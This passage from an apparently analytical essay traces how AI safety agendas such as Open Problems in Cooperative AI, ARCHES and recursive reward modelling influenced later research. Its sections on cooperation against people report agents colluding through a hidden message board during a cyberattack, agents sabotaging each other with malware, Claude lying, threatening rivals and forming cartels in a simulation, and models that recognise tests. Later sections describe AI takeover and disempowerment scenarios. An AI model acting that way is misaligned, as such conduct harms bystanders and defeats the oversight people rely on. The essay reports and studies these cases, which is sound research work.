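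Dafoe and colleagues also hoped that AI would help people cooperate with each other. The best-known example since then is DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" (2024), a language model that drafts a joint statement for a group of people who disagree. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Christopher Summerfield, who co-led the project, is one of three people given special thanks in the agenda. This suggests that the two groups of researchers were connected, but it doesn't show that the agenda led to the project.

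### What continued and what began

The agenda deserves little credit for the methods under the before-and-after test. LOLA appeared three years earlier, and Dafoe and colleagues cite it as a way for agents to learn to teach. The Melting Pot game Clean Up came from a 2018 paper led by Edward Hughes, who later co-wrote the agenda. Another Melting Pot game, about overharvesting apples, came from a 2017 paper. DeepMind was already studying social dilemmas when Open Problems in Cooperative AI described the field.

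Melting Pot and the agenda by Dafoe and colleagues probably developed side by side. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel co-wrote both papers, and the deadline for the conference that published Melting Pot fell only about seven weeks after the agenda came out. That was too little time to design 21 game worlds, build more than 80 tests and train agents for a billion steps in each world. Melting Pot closely fits the agenda's call for training environments in which cooperative abilities are necessary, learnable and measurable, but Leibo and colleagues cite the agenda only once, in a passing remark about measuring inequality.

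The contests are stronger evidence of influence. Trivedi and colleagues cite the agenda for their aim of building agents that are better at cooperation but not at coercion. The foundation helped pay for the work, and two of its staff co-wrote the report. Leibo was again a leading author, so this was partly another case of an author carrying out their own proposal, but more than 20 outside teams reached the final. The agenda and its foundation seem to have added shared tests, new participants and money to a line of research whose main ideas already existed.

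### From the benefits of cooperation to the risks

In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues wrote mostly about what people could gain from better cooperation, and discussed possible harms only in a short section near the end. The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025 and led by Lewis Hammond, is entirely about harm. Its 44 authors include three who also wrote the 2020 agenda (Hughes, Leibo and Kate Larson) and at least six people whose research the foundation had funded.

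As the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* explains, Hammond and colleagues distinguish three main types of failure. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they want the same thing. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they do cooperate, but in a way that harms others, such as by keeping prices high. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

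| Risk factor (2025) | What can go wrong | Closest idea in *Open Problems* (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to mistakes, deception or conflict | Understanding and communication |
| Network effects | A small change in how agents are connected changes how the whole system behaves | No close match |
| Selection pressures | Competition and repeated training favour bad behaviour | Competition may teach coercion along with cooperation |
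| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a dangerous feedback loop | No close match |
| Commitment and trust | Distrust prevents joint gains, or commitments serve malicious purposes | Commitment, and its use in threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Larger cooperative groups, seen mainly as a benefit |
| Multi-agent security | New kinds of attack become possible | Secure hardware and cryptography as aids to cooperation |

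The change is partly one of perspective. Of the 2025 report's three failure types, miscoordination and conflict are problems the 2020 agenda set out to solve, and only collusion was already on its list of harms. The list also included coercion, which the 2025 report covers under several headings.

The two documents differ most on emergent agency. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that cells had combined into organisms and tribes into states, and took this as a reason to expect larger and more inclusive cooperation to prevail. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues warned that many AI agents might combine into something with its own goals. The example of states fits both views, since large states have been better than tribes at both keeping the peace within their borders and waging war.

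### Cooperation against people

If AI systems become better at cooperating with each other, they may use this ability against people. Suppose a company has one agent write code and another check it. If both get more reward when the code passes, the checker can approve everything, and the company loses its safeguard.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately coordinated through a hidden message board during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the foundation that August, William Anderson reports that OpenAI believes one cause was that training agents to work under a coordinating agent had made them more willing to defer to others. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad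 behaviour without starting it.

Dafoe and colleagues had answered a related worry by proposing research on abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. One of their examples was an ordinary communication channel, because an agent can ignore it if listening doesn't benefit it. Being able to ignore messages protects an agent from threats, but it doesn't prevent collusion. Colluding agents both gain from talking, as on the hidden message board, so neither has a reason to ignore the other, and the victim is outside the conversation.

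A better reply is that uncooperative agents are dangerous too. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents slightly different goals and put them to work on the same code. They tried to shut each other down, and some used self-replicating malware. Competitive settings don't prevent collusion either. In a simulated business contest, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to two kinds of training, one on business tasks and one meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without them.

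Open Problems in Cooperative AI counts people's welfare in its definition of cooperation, so AI systems that collude against people are not cooperating well by that definition. The definition protects people only if researchers can test whether systems meet it, and the 2023 contest gave its top places to agents that looked after their own group at the expense of strangers. The risk of collusion is a good reason to score agents on how they affect outsiders as well as on how well they and their partners do, but it isn't a good reason to stop studying cooperation.

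### Agents in use as a rival explanation

The agenda had little influence on some of the newest research on groups of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient.

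The agents could not achieve both, so they had to decide whether to put lives or money first. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would have been $1,445 per patient.

A team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, usually built a less safe program than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when the team built it. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so the gap does not consistently grow with a model's ability.

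Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part, so often none of them tested the whole program, and agents that did notice harm sometimes treated it as another agent's job. Group chats and ordinary reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write the safety requirements at the start.

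These agents had no conflicting interests and, once they had a group chat, enough ways to communicate, but they still needed a clear division of responsibility, which Dafoe and colleagues would have called an institution. Yet Srinivasan and colleagues cite the agenda only as part of a "separate line of work" on games and reinforcement learning. They say their study builds most directly on another 2026 paper, which had found the same gap between teams and single agents. They also cite the 2025 risk report for its types of failure, so the agenda may have reached them indirectly, through the foundation.

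A simpler explanation for this kind of study is that companies now use teams of agents. Once developers sell systems in which a manager agent assigns work to others, researchers can see the failures for themselves, much as they noticed side effects when coding agents began deleting databases. This explains the earlier work less well, because LOLA, Melting Pot and the agenda all appeared before anyone was selling teams of language-model agents, and in February 2025 the foundation wrote that most of the dangers in its report had not yet emerged. Cooperative AI researchers were early to the subject, but the everyday use of agents is now probably drawing in more researchers than the agenda does.

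## What became of the twenty-nine directions in ARCHES

Critch and Krueger drew most of their twenty-nine directions from existing areas of AI research, and they expected researchers to pursue many of them for reasons unrelated to human extinction. Growth in one of these areas since 2020 is therefore weak evidence that ARCHES influenced anyone.

| Group | Directions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Busy before 2020 | 1 (transparency), 6 (preference learning) | Researchers had published well-known methods for both by 2017 |
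| | 2 (calibrated confidence) | *Concrete Problems* asked for it in 2016 |
| | 3 (formal verification of learning systems) | Reluplex, a tool for checking neural networks, appeared in 2017 |
| | 5, 7, 8 (models of limited reasoning, human beliefs and human thinking) | Cognitive scientists had built such models by 2015 |
| | 10, 11 (accepting correction, deferring to people) | ARCHES builds on five papers from 2015 to 2017 |
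| | 13, 14 (models of coordination, readable messages between machines) | The main framework for 13 dates from 2002; by 2017 researchers were translating messages that agents had invented |
| | 25 (shared control of a system) | Surveys of the cryptographic methods existed by 2001 |
| Grown since by other routes | 4, 22, 23 (helping people deliberate, modelling committees, settling disputes over facts) | Debate experiments and DeepMind's Habermas Machine |
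| | 16, 17 (reporting and human oversight in hierarchies of systems) | Companies began to sell teams of agents under a manager agent |
| | 19 (learning ethics) | Anthropic trains Claude on written principles |
| | 20 (systems that allow for being copied or tested) | Researchers found that language models can often recognise a test |
| | 26 (capacity oversight criteria) | Legal thresholds for computing, from 2023 |
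| | 28 (protection against modification) | Laboratories began to guard their models against theft and tampering |
| Pursued by the authors or close colleagues | 12 (programs that read each other's code) | Critch's papers of 2016 and 2022 |
| | 24 (settling disputes over plans) | Work at Berkeley on systems that assist several people |
| | 29 (equilibria that include humans) | Later essays on how machines might displace people, but few experiments |
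| Little pursued | 9 (general methods for shutdown and handover) | Tests of whether models resist shutdown are common, but general methods for handing over a task are not |
| | 15, 18, 21, 27 (detecting relationships between systems, passing on a purpose, private committees, social contracts) | No shared test or well-known series of papers |

Some of these placements are debatable, and the last group is the least certain, because a small line of work may exist under another name. Direction 20 has grown, but its focus has changed. ARCHES suggested that a system unsure whether it was in a test might accept shutdown more readily, whereas researchers now worry that a model that recognises a test will behave well only while the test lasts.

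### Computing power as a trigger for oversight

Direction 26 concerns what resources should bring a research group under outside inspection, and it is the closest of the directions to later law. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the 10²⁶ threshold in its own law that September. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk.

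Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

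These rules take much the same form as those Critch and Krueger described. A measurable resource triggers oversight, as it does for large farms, and the stricter American figure for biology resembles another of their precedents, American health authorities' guidelines for genetic research. But Direction 26 called for experiments, and eventually a theory, to establish which capacities are necessary or sufficient for prepotence. The legal figures are instead round numbers close to the size of the largest models at the time. Nobody has shown that either marks a dangerous level, and as algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing. The rules also have no equivalent of the strictest category in ARCHES, computing that nobody should do.

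Neither the American order nor the European act cites research for its figure, so neither documents a link to ARCHES. Research on scaling is a more likely source. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. In January 2020, four months before ARCHES came out, Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as developers use more computing to train them. After that, anyone who wanted a simple way to estimate a model's power in advance would probably have thought of training compute. Amodei is therefore more likely than Critch or Krueger to have helped bring about the thresholds, though through his work on scaling and not through *Concrete Problems*.

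### One system that serves several people

Directions 22 to 24 concern a committee that shares one AI system. The system might predict what the committee would decide after a longer meeting, help members settle disputes over facts, or find a plan they can all accept even though they still disagree.

Critch had worked on the last of these with Stuart Russell in 2017. Suppose two companies share a system. One thinks there is an 80% chance that demand will rise, and the other thinks there is an 80% chance that it will fall. If they take turns, each gets its way half the time. If they agree that the system will favour the first company when demand rises and the second when it falls, each expects to get its way 80% of the time. Critch and Russell proved that an efficient plan for people with different beliefs generally shifts priority towards whoever predicted better. The companies in effect bet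 against each other, and the loser may regret the deal.

Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang and others at Berkeley soon took up a related problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), which studied a robot that watches several people, infers what each wants and then helps them all. People have a reason to exaggerate. Somebody who slightly prefers apples to oranges could pretend to want only apples, so that the robot picks more of them. A 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows that if there are more than two possible outcomes and no single person decides, any fixed rule for combining people's choices sometimes rewards strategic behaviour. The Berkeley team avoided this problem by having people pick fruit for themselves first. Someone who pretends then gets less of the fruit they really want from their own picking, so people do best by being honest if their own work supplies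 a large enough share of the total.

Critch joined the team for the paper's second version in December 2020, but the work was clearly under way before ARCHES. The first version appeared in July, less than two months after ARCHES, and extended a method that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others had published in 2016.

The larger growth came after companies started training language models on the judgements of many people at once. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that the usual way of training a reward model on these judgements amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. Each answer gets 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the reward model prefers B, although three of the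 five people like A best. Developers who train a reward model this way are using a voting rule without realising it. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer, Russell and others argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using voting theory.

Russell and several others involved in this work were Critch's colleagues, so ARCHES may have influenced it through conversation. But the success of human feedback is enough to explain the work. ARCHES does deserve some credit for predicting that once one person could reliably instruct a system, the problem of many people sharing it would follow. With chatbots, that problem followed within about three years.

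### Programs that read each other's code

Directions 12 and 29 start from the fact that a program, unlike a person, can show another program exactly how it will decide. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, players who can't inspect each other's reasoning each do better by defecting, so both get −2 instead of the −1 they would get by cooperating. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs that read each other's code before choosing.

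One such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both get −1. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets −2 at best, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch's 2016 paper, points out that it is fragile, because adding a comment to one program makes the other defect even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

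A sturdier program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two of these seem to be stuck, since each has to know what the other will do first. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) showed that they do cooperate, by means of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "φ has a proof". Löb's theorem states that in ordinary arithmetic,

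if □φ → φ has a proof, then φ has a proof.

Let φ be the sentence "both programs cooperate". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose that φ has a proof. Each program will find it and cooperate, so φ is true.
2. Step 1 uses only facts about the two programs' code, which arithmetic can express. So □φ → φ has a proof.
3. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof.
4. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

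The third step is the surprising one. Löb's argument uses a self-referential sentence ψ, "if ψ has a proof, then φ." If ψ had a proof, arithmetic could also prove that ψ has a proof, and the two together would give a proof of φ. By assumption, φ is true if it has a proof. So if ψ has a proof, then φ is true. This statement is ψ itself, so we have proved ψ. Since ψ has a proof, φ follows.

These programs can search forever, which no real program can do. Critch's 2016 paper limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters and shows that two such programs still cooperate if *k* is large enough. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists how large *k* must be as one of the field's open problems.

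After ARCHES, Critch developed the subject with two Berkeley colleagues in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), which compared two programs. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Each program can only search for proofs up to a certain length, and this limit matters even in easy cases. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if its limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short. If its limit is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

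Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when *k* is large, while two copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though CUPOD sounds more generous. The mutual defection again follows from Löb's theorem, this time with φ as "both programs defect". Critch and colleagues concluded that game theorists could not yet reliably predict the outcome of a single game between programs of this kind, and they listed ten open problems.

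One problem was what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved it in November 2026, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with a symmetry argument. If you swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC's code, you get CUPOD. The same swap turns any proof about the programs into another valid proof of equal length, so one program must cooperate while the other defects. DUPOC cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will, so DUPOC must be the one that defects. It gets 0 and CUPOD gets −3. The result holds for every *k*, in the particular proof system that the researchers specified. They checked it in the proof-checking language Lean, along with answers to several of the other problems, and found that one of the 2022 paper's examples was wrong.

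Real systems seldom see all of each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information. A cautious program might cooperate if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that it faces an opponent whose cooperation it can prove. If the chance is 70%, it cooperates, but with partial information it can be wrong and lose. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, programs cooperated more when they had more information.

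Duclaux and colleagues see that as a warning, because they use cooperation in the game as a model of collusion, such as two AI systems agreeing not to report each other to a human supervisor. Critch and Krueger had raised this danger in 2020, writing that Direction 12 could be harmful if it helped machines coordinate with each other faster than with people.

Language models have made the setting less abstract. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs to play against each other, and found that the programs included both cooperative and deceptive strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately, without formal proofs. Conitzer and others have studied programs that run each other's code instead of proving things about it. To avoid an endless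 loop, each program has a small probability of acting without running the other's code.

The order of events gives little reason to think ARCHES caused any of this. The 2014 paper came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in April 2013. Christiano co-wrote it, and it thanks Critch and Steinhardt for comments. Critch proved the bounded theorem four years before ARCHES. Some of the later funding came through the rival agenda, since Conitzer and Max Kleiman-Weiner have both had grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

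Direction 29 has progressed much less. It concerns when a person could hold a stable place among machines that have no reason to replace them. In Critch and Krueger's example, a business owner hands over a blog's layout to a marketing firm, then its headlines and finally all the writing, because competitors have done the same and rank higher in searches. They suggested modelling the person as a program *P* and looking for a system *Q* such that *P* and *Q* form a program equilibrium. This works only if *P* predicts the person well. The papers described above all study programs that face other programs, so the human half of the problem remains open.

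### What Critch and Krueger did next

ARCHES does not rank its twenty-nine directions. Six months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch scored ten existing research areas and called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
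| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

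Critch gave preference learning and robustness 1 out of 10 each, although they cover much of what *Concrete Problems* had asked for. He thought robustness work, for example, would get done anyway, because companies can't sell products that fail in new conditions. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, a large part of cooperative AI, scored only 2, because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast machines that might endanger people.

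Critch's case for the high scores is about politics as much as engineering. The public will make demands of AI companies, such as being fair or not causing extinction, and companies can dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away. Dismissing it is much harder once researchers have published a method. One reader agreed that companies have strong reasons to solve the easier problems, but was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would solve the rest.

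The ranking did not describe how extinction might happen, so Critch described several ways in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021). In the main scenario, companies adopt software that does managers' jobs. The most automated firms make deals fastest and prefer to deal with each other, until mining, building, transport and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs no people. Goods are cheap and nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree something is wrong, they depend on the web too much to stop it, and it gradually uses up the farmland, water and air they need.

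Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate in time to keep up. The ending doesn't change, because competition drives the process whichever company takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's. If so, making each AI system obey its owner is not enough, and somebody also has to reduce the competitive pressure. The stories are vivid, but they aren't evidence, and they assume governments fail at every stage.

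Critch's forum profile lists 204 points and 37 comments for the ranking, and 271 points and 64 comments for the essay.

The production web appeared again in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale risks by who is to blame. The classification depends, in order, on whether one group is mainly accountable for the technology, and whether that group expected a major effect on society, expected harm, intended harm, and was acting for a state. This gives six types of risk, and the production web illustrates the first, in which nobody in particular is responsible. The paper's short history of technical approaches to AI risk lists *Concrete Problems* but not ARCHES. TASRA has had some reach beyond Critch's circle, and is one of the sources for *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from existing classifications. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial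 Intelligence* (2025) later returned to extinction, which TASRA had not treated separately.

Krueger's later technical work was closer to *Concrete Problems* than to the parts of ARCHES about many people and many systems. Besides the paper on reward hacking with Skalse, Krueger co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with Lauro Langosco and others. They trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, running past the coin to the end of the level.

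Krueger returned to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), written with Jan Kulveit and four others. As Levine summarises the argument, competition pushes people to delegate to technology they don't understand, and those who refuse lose out. Companies, states and armies have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they consist of humans, but they may stop doing so once they consist mostly of AI agents, so people could lose control without any system rebelling. ARCHES had listed economic displacement and "human enfeeblement" as conditions that make extinction more likely, and the 2025 paper makes them the main danger. Of everything that followed ARCHES, this paper and the production web continue its central idea most directly, and each involved one of its two authors.

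### What people cite ARCHES for

Three works that cite ARCHES do so without taking up any of its twenty-nine directions. Dafoe and colleagues mention it in a footnote as a recent agenda that partly emphasises cooperation. The blogger jbkjr cites it for the difference between safety and existential safety, and adds that people could make self-driving cars perfectly safe and still die out from the combined effects of many systems. Critch's ranking cites it as the basis for its scores. These three works are too small a sample to show what most readers did with ARCHES, and Critch co-wrote it.

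Researchers who did take up a direction tended to credit a narrower work than ARCHES. Duclaux and colleagues attribute the problem they solved to the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell, and Levine refers mathematicians to the same paper. Counting citations of ARCHES would miss this influence, although the underlying ideas are older than ARCHES.

### Why the directions had limited uptake

ARCHES did not rank its twenty-nine directions, and this probably mattered more than its length. A student choosing one project had no advice on which direction to pick, and Critch's later ranking covered broad research areas instead of the directions themselves. The length, about 105 pages, must have put some people off, but each direction takes up only two or three pages and readers can skip the rest.

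The history of Direction 12 suggests that the shortage of well-defined tasks was a more important reason. In ARCHES it was a page and a half about transparency and deception. In 2022 Critch and colleagues turned part of it into exact questions about short programs, and four years later a team mostly based in Zurich answered several of them. Researchers can tell when they have solved a question as exact as "DUPOC against CUPOD". Nobody turned the other directions into exact questions, so it is hard to say what would count as solving "social contract learning", for example.

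Funding might have made up for this, but ARCHES had no equivalent of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which paid people to work out what the broad headings of its agenda meant in practice. The Future of Life Institute's fellowships were for existential safety in general, so they gave researchers no particular reason to choose one of the twenty-nine directions.

Critch and Krueger also deliberately limited their audience. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that someone who finds extinction from AI ridiculous can read *Concrete Problems* without difficulty, but that ARCHES would not "go down easy" with that reader. Critch had met AI researchers who dismissed the risk because robots couldn't yet fold laundry. Such skepticism was an obstacle for ARCHES in 2020, but it is a poorer explanation for the paper's reception after 2023, the year hundreds of scientists signed a statement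 on the risk of extinction from AI. By then, though, newcomers had more recent work to read, written with language models in mind.

All this assumes that *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) was meant to get its directions carried out. On the paper's web page, Critch gives two other goals, which are to show the many ways AI research bears on existential safety and to introduce the concept of prepotence. He also hoped the paper would help bring existential safety into discussions of AI safety and ethics. By that standard, it succeeded with a reader like jbkjr, who stopped assuming that aligned systems are enough, even if that reader never wrote a paper. The word "prepotence" hardly spread, so the second goal mostly failed. Progress on the first is very hard to measure, since people rarely record what changed their minds.

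ARCHES was also early. In 2020, when few people had used even one capable AI assistant, Critch and Krueger were writing about committees and rival firms with many of them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) has whole sections on failures in agents' interactions and governance, which in ARCHES's terms is multi/multi delegation. An agenda can prepare a few people years before the problem arrives, and Critch and Krueger are the best examples. But officials who watch companies deploy agents will notice these failures whether or not anyone warned them in 2020, so Critch and Krueger's being right doesn't show that people listened to them.

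## Other agendas of the same years as a test

*Concrete Problems* had experiments that anybody could run, authors at leading laboratories and a four-year head start on the other two agendas. Any of these could explain why it led to more research than ARCHES, and three documents are too few to tell the explanations apart. Four more agendas from the same years help, because each shares something with one of the three, such as its date, subject or lead author.

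### The same problems without the experiments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced an agenda on machine learning on 27 July 2016, five weeks after *Concrete Problems*. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight problems in keeping learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems become more capable. Andrew Critch, one of its four authors, later co-wrote ARCHES.

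A chart in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) matches these problems, at least roughly, with four of the five in *Concrete Problems*. "Impact measures" correspond to side effects, "informed oversight" to scalable oversight, "inductive ambiguity identification" to distributional shift and "generalizable environmental goals" to reward hacking. Safe exploration has no counterpart. Conversations with Paul Christiano help explain the overlap, since Taylor and colleagues say they inspired some of their topics.

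Amodei and colleagues asked for a speech recogniser whose stated confidence stays accurate in noise, which a student could try to build. Taylor and colleagues instead wanted guarantees that after a certain period a system would make no significant mistakes, even if it was far more capable than any existing system. They considered conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of possible answers containing the right one about 95% of the time, and judged it insufficient because a single error might do too much damage.

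MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on the new agenda, and MIRI (2016) expected modest progress from five researchers, including Taylor and Critch. MIRI rates its own progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and classes most work on the agenda as either error tolerance or value specification. It had predicted a 3 for both in 2016, but its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) records a 1 and a 2, and predicts a 1 for both in 2017. MIRI's older work on reasoning about unproved mathematical statements scored 5 in 2016. The agenda was only five months old at the end of 2016, which partly explains the low scores, but progress remained slow.

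Taylor, who officially led the project, mostly worked on other things and came to think that the problems were very hard. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong idea of how to solve them. For some, such as getting a system to pursue goals in the outside world instead of in its own sensory data, it was not clear that anyone could state the problem mathematically. Concrete Problems in AI Safety had avoided this difficulty with its example of a room full of vases, where researchers could count the broken vases without a general definition of a side effect.

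MIRI was outside mainstream machine learning, and its authors had less standing there than people at Google Brain or OpenAI. That might explain why outsiders did not take up the eight problems, but not why MIRI's own staff made so little progress, since they needed no persuading and MIRI had planned to pay for the work. The case therefore supports the view that a problem needs a clear test of success and that capable authors with a budget are not enough.

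MIRI also reported that *Concrete Problems* led it to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on building collaborations with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. Citation counts would not show this effect. According to its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI had decided by November 2018 to share less of its research by default. It has since made policy and communications its top focus. Its researchers returned to the eight problems from time to time, but mostly did not find them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

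### A plan that followed its author to another laboratory

In the same month, six people at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), an agenda on learning goals from human feedback. One of them, David Krueger, was then an intern and later co-wrote ARCHES. The six started from the method of the 2017 human-preferences paper and asked how far it could be extended, and what to do when people can no longer judge the results.

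Their answer was recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on a task they can judge without help, then use that agent to help them judge a second agent on a harder task. The second helps with a third, and so on. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading every draft would take far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are each easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers in the ordinary way.

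The plan depends on the assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it, as it is for many puzzles. For example, finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, though Leike and colleagues argue that asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging the easier task again. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

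They also listed five challenges and ten approaches that might address them. Four of the challenges closely resemble problems in *Concrete Problems*: the amount of human feedback, inputs unlike the training data, reward hacking and outcomes too harmful to risk even once. The fifth is that an agent may learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward.

Leike took the plan along when changing jobs. According to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike had worked on human feedback and recursive reward modelling during four years at DeepMind, and joined OpenAI in early 2021. That September, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, described a system with three stages:

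1. A program cuts a book into passages. People write summaries of some passages and compare the model's summaries of others, and the model learns from both.
2. The program joins the summaries of neighbouring passages, and the model learns to summarise these in the same way.
3. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

The judges never had to read the book. Collecting the same feedback without this method would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. The summaries were sensible but often left out important details, and only about 5% of the books received one as good as a human-written summary. A judge who sees only earlier summaries can't notice what they left out, which is one way the mistakes that worried Leike and colleagues could build up.

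Wu and colleagues credit scalable oversight to *Concrete Problems* and write that Leike's 2018 agenda and a similar proposal that year by Christiano and others directly inspired their approach. Leike and Christiano managed the team, so Wu and colleagues were crediting their own managers. OpenAI had also worked on human feedback since 2017 and might well have built the system without an agenda from DeepMind.

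The plan was most influential a year later. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu, names recursive reward modelling as the basis of the company's main direction for tasks that people can't evaluate directly. In one project, a model criticised its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. According to Wiblin, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a team that Leike co-led 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike left for Anthropic in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

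Outsiders took up the agenda less. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, counted recursive reward modelling among the "major contenders", which shows that other safety researchers took it seriously but not that they worked on it. This case fits the history of Christiano's work on human feedback. An author employed at a large laboratory can carry out an agenda. The computing resources came years after the document, when the author already led a team.

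### The same lead author, two years earlier

Before *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Allan Dafoe wrote *AI Governance* (2018), an agenda of questions for political scientists, economists and others about how societies could manage advanced AI. Its three parts cover the technical landscape, AI politics and what good governance would look like. The first draft dates from July 2017 and the finished version from August 2018.

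While the agenda was still in progress, Dafoe told Wiblin in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* that almost a dozen people were already working on AI governance at the Oxford centre. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanks the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding. The agenda mainly described and organised work that people at the centre were doing or planned to do.

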